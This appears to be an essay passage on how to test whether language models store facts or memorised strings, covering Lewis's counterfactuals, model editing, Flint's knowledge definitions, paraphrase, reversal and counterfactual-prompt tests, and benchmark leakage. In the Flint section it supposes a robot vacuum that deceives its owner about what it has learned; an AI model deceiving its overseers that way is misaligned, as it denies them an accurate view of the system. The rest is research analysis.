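If Paris had never been France's capital, it might not have the Eiffel Tower, because Eiffel's company built the tower for a world's fair that might have been held elsewhere. A world in which only the legal title of capital moves to Lyon has a real precedent in the Netherlands, where Amsterdam is the capital but the government is in The Hague. Swapping the names "Paris" and "Lyon" throughout the text would produce none of these worlds, because it would also put Lyon on the Seine.

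The best-known account of how to choose among such worlds is the philosopher David Lewis's. He holds that "if it were that A, it would be that C" is true when some world where both A and C hold is more similar to ours, overall, than any world where A holds and C doesn't. *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis, 1979) answers an objection from Kit Fine about what "similar" means. The sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true. But a world where he presses it and the signal fails in the wire looks far more like ours than a world in ruins does, so the analysis seems to make the sentence false.

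Lewis replied that everyday similarity is the wrong kind. To get the right answer about Nixon, he ranked four considerations, from most to least important:

1. Avoid large, widespread and varied violations of natural law.
2. Maximise the region of space and time in which the two worlds match perfectly.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters that concern us greatly.

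Suppose a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, against the laws of our world, and he presses the button. This small miracle lets the whole past before it match ours perfectly, which outweighs the violation of law. If the laws are deterministic, a world where he presses the button without any miracle would have to differ from ours all the way back. A second small miracle could stop the signal in the wire, but it would gain only approximate similarity afterwards, because Nixon's fingerprints would still be on the button and his memories would be different. Restoring a perfect match would take a large miracle, because every such trace would have to be erased. The nearest world where Nixon presses the button is therefore one where the missiles launch.

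This ordering makes the frozen-model problem worse in the France example, because the later a world departs from actual history, the longer it matches that history perfectly. The nearest worlds where Lyon is the capital today would be ones where a few politicians voted differently at the last moment when their votes could still have led to the capital moving. If that moment came after training, the model has the same weights in those worlds as in ours.

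Putting a date on the fact doesn't solve the problem. If we suppose that Lyon was the capital when people wrote the training text, the nearest worlds are again ones where the capital had moved very recently and most documents still name Paris. To reach a world where nearly all the text names Lyon, we would have to reason backwards that Lyon must have been the capital for a long time for so many books to name it. Lewis calls this back-tracking. He accepts it in special conversational settings but excludes it from the standard reading. The tester therefore needs a different supposition, such as that Paris never became the capital.

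Lewis wrote that his ranking leaves plenty of vagueness. In one of his examples, if Julius Caesar had been in command in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, or else catapults. Either answer can be right in a suitable context, but not both in the same context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactuals presents this example alongside W. V. Quine's question of whether Bizet would have been Italian or Verdi French if the two had been compatriots. Quine thought that no state of the world could settle the question.

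Lewis's fourth consideration also causes trouble, because it gives little or no weight to keeping particular facts the same. Suppose you decline to bet on a coin, and it lands heads. It seems true that you would have won if you had bet on heads, but this requires keeping a later particular fact, the way the coin landed. The same problem arises with the 2024 Olympics, which Paris hosted. Whether a model should still name Paris as the host if the government had moved to Lyon in 1990 depends on whether the choice of host was independent of where the government sat, and we can't determine that from similarity between worlds.

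Topey, in *Saving sensitivity*, suggests that sensitivity appeals to philosophers because they understand counterfactuals relatively well, compared with the kind of responsiveness to the truth that sensitivity stands in for. That advantage mostly disappears for a trained model, because the general theory of counterfactuals, though well developed, doesn't specify which corpus the model would have been trained on. The general theory is also disputed. Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, argues that both "similar" and "the most" have structural problems.

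### What an edited model ought to believe

Researchers ran into the same difficulty with model editing, the practice of changing single facts in a trained model. They typically adjust the weights until the model completes "The Space Needle is in" with "London", then check whether related answers change as they should. Hase and colleagues argue that in many cases nobody has worked out how those answers should change. They describe twelve open problems, several of which apply to any counterfactual test.

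The right response to new information depends on background beliefs, so two rational observers can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. An example is Carl Hempel's raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple should be evidence that ravens are black. The strength of that evidence depends on how many objects remain unseen. If the apple was the last unseen object in the world, and every raven so far was black, seeing it proves that all ravens are black. If billions of other objects remain unseen, the apple is very weak evidence.

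Suppose an edit to a model makes Lyon the capital of France. If the model previously represented capitals as the largest cities in their countries, it should now represent Lyon as larger than Paris. It should not do so if it gave more weight to countries such as Australia and Brazil, whose capitals are not their largest cities. A tester who marks either answer wrong without checking what else the model represents may be penalising a reasonable inference.

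Another problem is that a counterfactual premise can fit *many possible worlds*. If a reliable source tells us that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian or both something else, so it is unclear what probability the model should give to "American". The problem is especially bad for denials. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, they could live in many other places, and we would have little reason to prefer one. Nozick's third condition starts from a denial of this kind.

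Some edits have *unknown consequences*. If a tester edits a model to believe that the moon is made of cheese, it's unclear whether the model should also believe that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and that somebody told the public it was rock. The more drastic the edit, the harder it is to say what should follow from it. Testers still want to try drastic edits, because a method that can change a model's central beliefs is probably a strong one.

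Finally, an edit usually has *missing context*. A pair such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London" comes without a source, evidence or surrounding conversation. If a person heard this, the change in her other beliefs would depend on whether she thought someone had moved the tower, London had built a copy, or the speaker was joking. Asking human judges for the right answers doesn't remove the difficulty. Experts told that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate may disagree about how likely it is to be venomous, and if they split into two opposed camps, averaging their answers gives an estimate that neither camp holds.

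### A small world with exact answers

To get round these problems, Hase and colleagues built a world in which the right answer can be calculated. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and generated short sentences about them using ten relations, such as "educated at" and "occupation". Five of the relations influence the other five. For example, where someone studied makes some occupations more likely than others. The text came to 204 million tokens and covered about 100,000 true facts, with some deliberately false sentences mixed in. They used it to train a small Transformer (the usual design for language models) with 83 million weights from scratch, and the model learned more than 90% of the facts.

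They then fitted a statistical model to the same text, to serve as an ideal reasoner. It starts with a count of one for every possible answer and adds one for each sentence that gives that answer:

P(school | person) = (1 + sentences naming that school) ÷ (the same quantity summed over all schools)

For an occupation, it averages over the schools the person might have attended:

P(occupation | person) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school | person), summed over schools

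Suppose there are five schools, nine sentences put Anna at school A, and one puts her at school B. The probability that she went to B is (1 + 1) ÷ (10 + 5), or about 13%. If 60% of people from B become politicians, against 5% from each of the other schools, the chance that Anna is a politician is about 12%. Then an edit changes her school to B, and the statistical model counts the edit as 1,000 new sentences (one of two weightings in the study). The probability of B rises to 1,002 ÷ 1,015, or about 99%, and the chance that she is a politician rises to about 59%. A language model that updated rationally on the same evidence would give the same figures.

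Hase and colleagues edited the language model with a light form of finetuning and compared the results with the ideal reasoner on 5,000 test cases. The edits nearly always worked on the edited sentence and barely affected sentences about other people, but they failed on facts that depended on the edited one. Where an edit should have changed the answer to a dependent question, the language model's answer agreed with the ideal reasoner's in only 1% of cases, down from 97% before the edit, and the average gap between their probabilities grew from 0.34 to 0.59. In one case, the edit gave the writer Grace Stone Coates a new university, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician but didn't. The model also didn't come to accept the sentence stating that the new claim "is true".

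This is close to what happens when someone overwrites one row in the table of strings. But the editing method isn't necessarily the cause. The text gave each person's school and occupation separately, so the model could memorise both without using one to predict the other. If it did, it had no learned link through which an edit to one could change the other. The model was also tiny even by 2024 standards, and Hase and colleagues say that a larger one might do better. Earlier studies of larger pretrained models had already found that edits fail to carry over to related facts, although those studies had no exact probabilities for comparison.

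### Knowledge inside a closed physical system

Counts of sentences can define the right answer in the Wikidata world because its designers wrote the rules. Alex Flint, an independent researcher, looked for a definition of knowledge that doesn't depend on such outside help. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint (2021) imagines a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside, and asks what it would mean, in purely physical terms, for knowledge to be building up in one region of it. The definition may not assume that anything in the container is an agent or a computer. Flint wanted such a definition because if a robot vacuum cleaner had learned a great deal about human psychology, its owner would want to know, and asking the machine wouldn't help if it was trying to deceive her.

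Flint tried four definitions and found a counterexample to each:

- *Resemblance.* A region holds knowledge if it comes to look more like its surroundings. But a map stored in computer memory looks nothing like the land.
- *Mutual information*, which measures how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another. But light bouncing off the Earth leaves tiny traces in an orbiting rock, so the rock would count as learning about human affairs.
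- *Mutual information in a digital system*, counting only states such as the zeros and ones in a computer. But a machine that merely records everything would then know more than a person who understands what she has seen.
- *Effects on action.* A region holds knowledge if it makes something's actions better fitted to its particular surroundings. But a ship's crew might draw an accurate map of a coast and then sink before anyone used it.

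The last of these comes closest to a tracking test. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), Flint imagines a computer-driven go-kart that has observed an approaching right turn. Just before the turn, we move the kart to a left turn instead. Flint proposes measuring how much the kart had learned by how much worse it handles the left turn than if it had been approaching one all along. A kart that drives straight until it hits a wall does equally well either way, so by this measure it had learned nothing about the turn.

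A frozen language model is like the kidnapped kart. If it is moved to a world where Lyon is the capital of France, it does worse than a model trained there. By Flint's test, this is a sign that it had learned something, but on the literal reading of Nozick, the fact that it still answers "Paris" counts against it. The two disagree because Flint compares the model with what it would have become if it had been in the other world from the start. However, a table of strings also does worse after the move, so the test shows that a system has learned something about its surroundings, but not in what form.

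The sunken map might also count as knowledge because someone would have used it if the ship had survived. Flint answers with a ship sailing into a storm that is certain to destroy it. More generally, a closed system has only one history. To say what would have happened otherwise, someone has to decide which part of the system to change and which to leave alone, and a physical description of the system doesn't include that decision. Even mutual information requires a range of alternative states with probabilities, so it can't be calculated from a single snapshot, such as the weights of a trained model.

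In a comment on the post, John Wentworth proposed a picture in which an agent chooses an action for every possible state of the world, but must choose the same action in any two states it can't tell apart. For example, a medieval smith who can't distinguish two kinds of iron has to work them the same way, and a note that correctly names the kind removes that restriction. This picture makes information easy to define, but only because it starts with a list of possible states.

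### Ways to fix the alternative

If neither the model nor a general theory supplies the alternative world, the tester has to supply it. There are four common ways to do this, and each involves a trade-off.

A *synthetic world with known rules* gives exact answers, as in the Wikidata study, but is less realistic. The models are usually small, and the facts depend on one another in a few prescribed ways. The right answers also depend on how the researchers choose to define them. Hase and colleagues note that a different statistical model, which let similar universities share evidence, would have given different right answers.

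A *written-out scenario* works with ordinary large models. For example, the tester specifies that the French parliament voted in 1988 to move, that the government arrived in Lyon in 1990, and that the Élysée Palace became a museum. Synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many generated documents written as though a claim were true, can start from such a description. The results apply to that scenario and perhaps not to others. The description has to be detailed enough to determine the right answers without stating them. If the documents mention that parliament sits in Lyon, a correct answer about the parliament no longer shows that the model inferred it.

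An *average over many worlds* avoids relying on a single counterfactual. Suppose the world where Paris never became the capital has a weight of 0.2, the one where the capital moved in 1990 has 0.5, and the one where the legal title changed has 0.3. If the president lives in Lyon with probability 0.99, 0.90 and 0.05 in these worlds, the model should give Lyon a probability of about 0.66. But the tester has to invent the weights. The average can also hide incoherence, because a model could give a suitable probability for each question separately while describing a France whose president lives in Lyon and whose entire government is in Paris. To catch this, the tester has to look at combinations of answers.

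An *intervention in a stated causal model* uses a diagram of which facts depend on which, instead of similarity. The tester sets one variable, "capital", to Lyon, cuts it off from its usual causes, and lets the change spread only to facts that depend on it. The parliament then moves to Lyon, while the Eiffel Tower stays in Paris. This also handles the coin, because how it lands doesn't depend on whether you bet. The method suits training too, where people can alter the text, the weights or the activations and hold the rest fixed.

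An intervention requires a definite setting, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a light that is on when two switches are both up or both down. Both are now up. If one or the other were down, the light would be off. If they were "not both up", it is hard to say whether the light would be off, because both might be down. Similarly, a tester can set the variable from "Lyon is the capital" but not from "Paris is not the capital", which doesn't specify another city. So this approach answers a narrower question than Nozick's, and it leaves out how Lyon became the capital. The result also depends on the diagram, so two testers who disagree about whether the president's residence depends on the legal capital will mark the same answer differently.

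## Tests that change the question

Changing the question is the easiest counterfactual test to run, because it needs no access to a model's training data or weights. These are the main changes, from smallest to largest:

| Change | Example | If the model has a memorised answer | If it represents the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Which city is France's capital? | Fails if the wording is unfamiliar | Paris |
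| Indirect reference | What is the capital of the country Napoleon ruled? | Fails | Paris, if it identifies France |
| Reversal | Paris is the capital of which country? | Fails | France |
| Entailment | Is France's capital further north than Austria's? | Guesses | Yes, if it also knows where the cities are |
| Changed numbers or names | A familiar puzzle about three tickets at €4 each, now with five tickets | €12 | €20, if it has a general method |
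| A different world | Suppose Lyon is the capital of France. Where does the president probably live? | Paris | Lyon, if it accepts the premise |

### Paraphrase and indirect reference

A model can fail on a paraphrase for reasons unrelated to memorisation. The new wording may be harder to read, leave out a detail that determined the answer, or lead the model to a different line of reasoning. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, trained small models to follow chains of linked variables, using worked solutions that never explained which branch to take. The models chose different branches under rewordings that kept the same meaning.

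An indirect reference, such as "the country Napoleon ruled" for France, describes the subject instead of naming it. The model has to work out that the country is France before it can use anything it has stored about the capital. To allow for this extra step, a tester can also ask which country Napoleon ruled, and count only the cases where the model gets that right.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, a study from March 2026, tried both changes on 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU in history, law, computer science, mathematics, biology and ethics. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase and an indirect version of each question. Six models, all released in 2024 or 2025, then answered all three versions. Their accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

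| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect | Change from original to indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3 | 69.8 | 68.8 | −14.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1 | 63.5 | 62.5 | −14.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 61.5 | −6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 67.7 | 59.4 | +0.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9 | 46.9 | 49.0 | −3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 26.0 | −3.2 |
| Average | 61.5 | 56.4 | 54.5 | −7.0 |

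Accuracy on the indirect questions fell by 19.8 points in both law and ethics, 13.5 in computer science, 8.3 in biology, 5.1 in mathematics and 2.1 in history.

The study treats these drops as evidence that the models relied on familiar wording, but it reports no check that the new versions kept the same correct answer. This matters most for the results for individual subjects, which rest on about 16 questions each. In law, the six models together gave 19 fewer correct answers out of 96. Three badly rewritten questions would explain 18 of those lost answers if all six models would otherwise have got them right. GPT-4o both wrote and answered the new versions, so the wording may have suited it.

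The figures also contain an error. The average drop is 7.0 points across models but 11.5 across subjects, and these should nearly match because each subject had about the same number of questions. The indirect scores do match, but the original scores average 61.5% across models and 66.0% across subjects. Every score in the table corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 96, except the original scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so those two probably come from a different set of questions. If the subject figures are right, the two models averaged about 69% on the original questions and lost about 15 points on the indirect ones. I would therefore not rely on the table's evidence that GPT-4o's score held steady.

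DeepSeek-R1's score is close to the 25% that guessing would give. The study suggests that R1 stored the questions in a "compressed conceptual form" that fails on new material. A simpler possibility is that the scoring program often failed to find the answer in R1's long replies.

Other results on paraphrase are just as uneven. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) rephrased questions about long documents supplied in the prompt. On one dataset, 2WikiMQA, accuracy fell from 83% to 50% for Qwen3-8B, stayed at 72% for GPT-4o, and rose from 63% to 80% for Phi-4. Familiarity with the original wording can't explain Phi-4's 17-point rise. If rewording alone can raise a score that much, it can presumably lower one by a similar amount.

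### Leaked questions and the need for a control

Familiarity can explain a lower score after rewording only if the model saw the original wording in training. Test questions can get into training data through web pages that contain the test, or through blog posts and teaching materials that discuss it.

The MMLU study looked for such leaks by searching the web for 513 questions, nine from each of the test's 57 subjects. It flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top search results along with the correct answer. That was true of 13.8% of the questions. The study estimated the resulting gain in accuracy at about 4 points by multiplying accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4, but it did not measure the gain.

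In a second check, which needs no search engine, the study hid one of the wrong options in a question, told the model which option was correct, and asked it to write the hidden one. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option word for word 14% of the time. This is some evidence of memorisation, because there are usually many possible wrong answers. In another version, the models correctly filled in a word missing from the question 47% of the time. Much of this could be ordinary prediction, because anyone who reads English can often fill in a missing word. The study compares the 47% with a chance rate of 0.002%, which assumes that a model without the question in memory would pick a word at random.

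Together, the two checks flagged 72.5% of questions as memorised. I think that figure is far too high to take at face value.

To connect leaks with the effect of rewording, a tester needs to compare leaked questions with unleaked ones. Suppose a model answers two groups of questions, one that was in its training data and one that wasn't, in their original wording and then reworded. With invented figures, in per cent:

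| | Original | Reworded | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions seen in training | 88 | 76 | 12 |
| Unseen questions | 80 | 74 | 6 |

Without the second row, we might blame the whole 12-point drop on familiarity. But the model can't have memorised the wording of questions it never saw, so their 6-point drop must have another cause, such as the rewording making questions harder or spoiling some of them. If it did the same damage to the seen questions, only the remaining 6 points can be put down to familiarity:

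(88 − 76) − (80 − 74) = 6

This assumes that rewording hurts performance equally in both groups, which may not be true if, for example, the seen questions are older and shorter. The 8-point gap on the original wording would be a worse estimate of familiarity, because widely copied questions may also be easier.

The control also needs many questions. If we treat the four scores as independent samples with 100 questions in each group, the standard error of the 6-point estimate is about 8 points, so the result could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each group, the standard error falls to about 2.5 points. (Using the same questions in both wordings would usually reduce it somewhat.)

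The MMLU study could not make this comparison because it left the questions it had searched for out of the rewording test. Instead, it compares subjects and argues that the largest drops came where leaks were most common, but the match is loose. Mathematics had one of the smallest drops, although science and technical subjects had the highest share of flagged questions, at 18.1%. Humanities had the lowest share, at 10.3%, yet ethics tied for the largest drop.

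### Reversed questions

A memorised string only lets a model get from "The capital of France is" to "Paris", while a single stored item linking France and Paris should work in both directions.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this on models that are now several generations old. They finetuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each fact. For some facts the name always came first, and for others the description always came first.

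When the description came before the name in training, the model gave the right name for 96.7% of questions that contained the description, but it answered only 0.1% of reversed questions correctly. When the name came first, it answered 50.0% of questions in the trained order correctly and 0.0% of reversed ones. When a reversed question asked for a name, the correct name was no more probable than a random one from the dataset, so the model wasn't close to the right answer. Larger models, more data and extra facts written in both orders made no difference.

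"The Reversal Curse" also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. The model could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. For example, people write about Tom Cruise's mother far more often than they describe him as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The celebrity result was weaker evidence than the finetuning result because nobody outside OpenAI knew what the training data contained.

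GPT-4 had no trouble reversing a fact when the prompt contained it, so the problem was how the model had learned or retrieved the fact, not the logic of reversal. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from controlled experiments on synthetic facts. Its models had learned what an inverse relation means, but failed because of the order of words in the training text. Models trained on both orders were almost equally accurate in the two directions.

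Newer models still have the problem in a milder form. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5, without intermediate reasoning, recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when they asked directly and 74% when they reversed the question. With reasoning, the gap shrank from about 9 points to 2.

I don't think the multiple-choice results mentioned earlier show that models link the two halves of a fact in both directions, although they have been taken to show this. If Tom Cruise is one of the options for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, the model can start from his name and recall his mother, which is the familiar direction. A model that reasons before answering can do the same by listing some famous actors and recalling each one's mother. A model with only one-way links would therefore also pass if it had some candidates to try.

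Answering reversed questions without options or reasoning is better evidence, but it still doesn't establish that the model uses one stored item for both directions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raised a small model's success on reversed questions from nearly zero to 50% by changing the mix of finetuning data. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) looked inside models that had learned to reverse facts by filling in hidden words. It found little sign of a shared representation, and the internal patterns fitted separate entries for the two directions. Reversal also required training in which the model had to predict the name that the reversed question asked for.

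The reversed question must also be fair. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two names doesn't always give a valid inverse. "Lyon is in France" doesn't imply that France is in Lyon, and "Which city is in France?" has many correct answers. Failing such a question is not evidence about how a model stores the original fact.

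### Facts that a model stores but fails to retrieve

A model may store a fact in a widely usable form but fail to retrieve it when the question is paraphrased in a particular way. A wrong answer to one paraphrase therefore does not show that the model has only memorised a string.

Calderon and colleagues found evidence that such failures are common, although rare facts cause them more than rewording does. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-read fifth of the study's Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-read fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-read pages but only 63.3% of those from the least-read. In models built for reasoning, turning reasoning on recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall, compared with 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. If reasoning only gave the models more chances to guess, it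 should have helped more evenly.

Still, these results don't show whether the model represents the fact or has memorised a string, because a memorised string would also count as encoded. Letting the model reason before it answers doesn't settle this either, because it could turn a paraphrase back into the familiar wording. Asked "Which city is France's seat of national government?", a model could write "This is asking for the capital of France. The capital of France is" and then add "Paris" from memory.

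A paraphrase test is more informative with reasoning switched off, because the model has less opportunity to restore the original wording. If the model fails, the tester can switch reasoning on and try again. Success then shows that the model had stored the answer somewhere, but it may have stored it only as a memorised string of text.

### Questions whose answers follow from the fact

An entailment test asks about something that follows from the fact, usually together with other facts. A memorised answer can't help unless the training text also contained the answer to the new question. "In which city does the French parliament sit?" is a weak test because many documents say that it sits in Paris.

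Comparisons are better tests. Around 190 countries give about 18,000 pairs, and people have probably never written down most of the answers to "Is the capital of this country further north than the capital of that one?" A table of memorised answers would need thousands of extra rows, but a system that stores each capital once, along with its latitude, could work out every answer.

A model can know a fact and still fail an entailment test because it lacks another fact the test requires. Suppose it knows 95% of capitals and the latitudes of 90% of those cities. Comparing the latitudes of two countries' capitals requires two capitals and two latitudes. If the gaps are independent, the model has all four facts for 0.95² × 0.90², or about 73%, of the pairs. If it guesses the rest and gets half of them right, it will score about 87%. A tester who expected 95% because the model knew 95% of the capitals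 would wrongly conclude that it couldn't use some of what it knew.

So the tester should ask for each fact separately, then look only at the pairs where the model got all four right. Failures on those pairs are more interesting, but they may still mean that the model is bad at combining facts rather than that it stored each one in isolation. Letting the model reason in writing helps distinguish these two explanations. If it writes down both latitudes correctly and then picks the wrong city, the problem is the comparison. Without written reasoning, the tester can't tell where the model went wrong unless they look at the steps inside the network, such as the one from Dallas to Texas described earlier.

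### Changed numbers and names

Changing a name in a factual question usually changes the fact, so we learn little about how a model stores the capital of France from its answer about Australia. This kind of test is better suited to checking whether a model has learned a method, and researchers mostly use it on arithmetic and word problems.

A model that has memorised the ticket puzzle will give the old answer, €12, when five people buy tickets instead of three. One that has a general method should get €20, and one that makes a careless mistake might give €24 or €9. The specific wrong answer therefore helps distinguish memorisation from carelessness, but a score that counts only right and wrong answers doesn't record it.

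The new numbers should also be about as hard as the old ones. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) makes familiar problems rarer by adding digits, turning whole numbers into decimals, or stating the problem in binary. Each change makes memorised answers less useful, but adding digits also makes a sum longer, so even someone who had never memorised any sums would make more mistakes.

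*Mirage of Mastery* (Kale and Nadadur, 2025) used small changes to tasks to study how models assess their own abilities. Four models wrote tasks in science, technology, engineering and medicine that they were confident of solving. Each model had 34 tasks per field, and each task had three altered versions. The alterations replaced technical terms, translated the instructions into German, Spanish or French, shifted every number by about 15%, and reordered lists. The models could attempt each altered task or declare it infeasible.

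GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each rejected 79% of the altered tasks, Mistral Large 58% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46%. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models' confidence had come from memorised problems. That is one possible reason, but the changes may also have introduced errors into the tasks. For example, if a task gives the sides of a right-angled triangle as 3, 4 and 5, shifting them by different amounts leaves a triangle without a right angle. Percentages may no longer add up to 100. Kale and Nadadur checked 10% of the samples by hand.

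The prompts also differed. The models first judged their own tasks while writing and validating them, then judged the altered tasks under a final prompt that offered "infeasible" as a choice. Running the unaltered tasks through the same prompt would have shown how many rejections came from the prompt alone. Without that control, 79% is hard to interpret, and I wouldn't attribute most of it to memorisation.

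### A different world in the prompt

The largest change is to describe a different world in the prompt and ask the model to reason within it. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) describe a task as a function that takes an input and background conditions and returns an output. They kept the task the same and changed the conditions, assuming that a model with a general method should do about as well as before.

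One of the 11 tasks in "Reasoning or Reciting?" was adding two-digit numbers in different bases. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and each column is worth nine times the one to its right. To add 35 and 28, we add 5 and 8 to get thirteen, which is one nine and four left over, so we write 4 and carry 1. Then 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 64. A model that adds in base 10 instead will answer 63.

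A model might fail simply because it hasn't understood the new conditions. To check for this, Wu and colleagues also asked for the next whole number after a given one, which requires knowing when to carry but not how to add. These were GPT-4's results, in per cent, with a prompt that told it to reason step by step in the two addition tests:

| Base | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
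| Next number | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Addition | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Addition after 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 mostly understood base 9 but could rarely add in it without examples. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but less common. Addition in base 9 is slightly harder because the sums are longer on average. That partly explains the poor results in base 9, but it can't easily explain why GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16.

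When Wu and colleagues increased the length of the numbers from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They see the slower decline in base 10 as a sign of memorised sums. But there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and GPT-4 can't have seen most of them added together. A well-practised procedure that works only in base 10 seems more likely. It would be narrower than a general understanding of addition but much broader than a table of answers.

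In another task, closer to factual knowledge, Wu and colleagues took logic problems whose premises were mostly true and rewrote the premises to contradict common sense. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7%, although the logic was the same. There were only 81 problems, so the drop amounts to 13 answers.

These results are for models from 2023. Reasoning models from 2025 did better on some versions of the test but still failed others. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) separates two kinds of question about computer programs. In an interventional question, the model works out the result of changing an input. In a counterfactual question, it must first use what actually happened to infer something hidden, then work out what would have happened with a different input. In coding tasks, QwQ-32B and o4-mini were nearly perfect on interventional questions but scored below half on counterfactual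 ones. Those failures may well come from the extra inference rather than from memorised answers.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested small models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on problems whose rules contradicted what the models had learned. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with 7 billion weights and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with 3 billion. *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic, showed models some examples, and counted how often they gave the answer that would be right in ordinary arithmetic. The less capable models kept doing so after many examples. Such answers are better evidence of reliance on memory than a lower score, because a model making arbitrary errors would rarely give the ordinary answer. All these models are small or at least a year old, so the results are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

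Fang and colleagues use the same idea to repair leaked tests. The tests ask questions about supplied documents, but a model that remembers the answers can ignore the documents. One of their checks removes the documents, and GPT-4o still answered 41% of the questions in the HotpotQA dataset. Another changes the question so that the old answer should no longer be right, and Claude 3 Haiku still gave the old answer in 40% of cases.

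After a leak is found, one test rewrites the passage that supports the answer so that it contradicts what the model has stored, for instance by moving an event from Dubai to Mars. This lowered most models' scores, with DeepSeek-V3 falling by 30% on HotpotQA. Scores fell less when the answers were replaced with randomly chosen alternatives, so some of the drop came from how strongly the new text contradicted memory. But the random alternatives also contradicted memory, so they don't show how much the editing alone lowered scores. A rewrite that kept the original answer would have shown this.

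A leak in LastingBench's sense is different from a memorised answer in the sense used here, because a model that represents the capital of France can answer without documents just as well as one that has memorised "Paris". LastingBench also flags any question where the model gets a rephrased version wrong, which would include ordinary mistakes. It flagged between 61% and 81% of the questions in each dataset. So LastingBench may be a good way to make models read the documents, but it doesn't show how they store what they already know.

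Any test that puts a counterfactual premise in the prompt has this limit. If the prompt says that Lyon is the capital of France, a model needs only that premise and the general knowledge that presidents live in capitals to answer that the president probably lives in Lyon. A model that had never encountered France could do equally well, and so could one that had only memorised "Paris" as a reply to one sentence. Unless someone has trained the model to treat facts in a prompt like facts it has already learned, success shows mainly that it can follow a premise.

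If the model answers "Paris" instead, we learn a little more. Suppose the tester also asks about an invented country, with a prompt saying that Velm is the capital of Dorvia. If the model readily answers "Velm" but keeps answering "Paris" in the French case, something it has stored is competing with the premise. That might be a single fact about the capital or a separate memory of the sentence "The president lives in Paris".

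## Tests that change the training data

If a model still answers "Paris" when the prompt gives Lyon as the capital of France, the answer must come from its training, but this test doesn't show which training texts produced it. A researcher who can retrain the model can remove or rewrite some of the texts and see whether the answer changes.

### Counterfactual memorisation

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, compared models that had a document in their training data with models that did not. They define the counterfactual memorisation of a document x as

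mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x)] for subsets S that contain x − E[M(A(S), x)] for subsets S that do not

Here S is a random subset of the training documents, and A(S) is the model trained on it. M is that model's accuracy on x, measured as the share of tokens in x that it predicts correctly from the tokens before them. E is the average over subsets and over the randomness in training.

The procedure has four steps:

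1. Draw many random subsets of the same size from the training documents.
2. Train one model from scratch on each subset.
3. For a given document, separate the models that had it in their subset from those that did not.
4. Average each group's accuracy on the document and subtract.

The same models can be used for every document, because each document divides them differently into those that were trained on it and those that weren't. In an invented example, eight models are each trained on a random half of a collection that includes a local newspaper's report on a village fair and a web page about Paris being the capital of France.

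| Model | Trained on the fair report? | Accuracy on it | Trained on the Paris page? | Accuracy on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.82 | Yes | 0.91 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.78 | No | 0.89 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.85 | No | 0.90 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.75 | Yes | 0.88 |
| 5 | No | 0.42 | Yes | 0.90 |
| 6 | No | 0.38 | No | 0.87 |
| 7 | No | 0.45 | Yes | 0.91 |
| 8 | No | 0.35 | No | 0.90 |

The fair report scores 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40, and the Paris page scores 0.90 − 0.89 = 0.01. The report scores higher because models that had not seen it could not predict its details, whereas models that had not seen the Paris page could predict it from the many similar pages.

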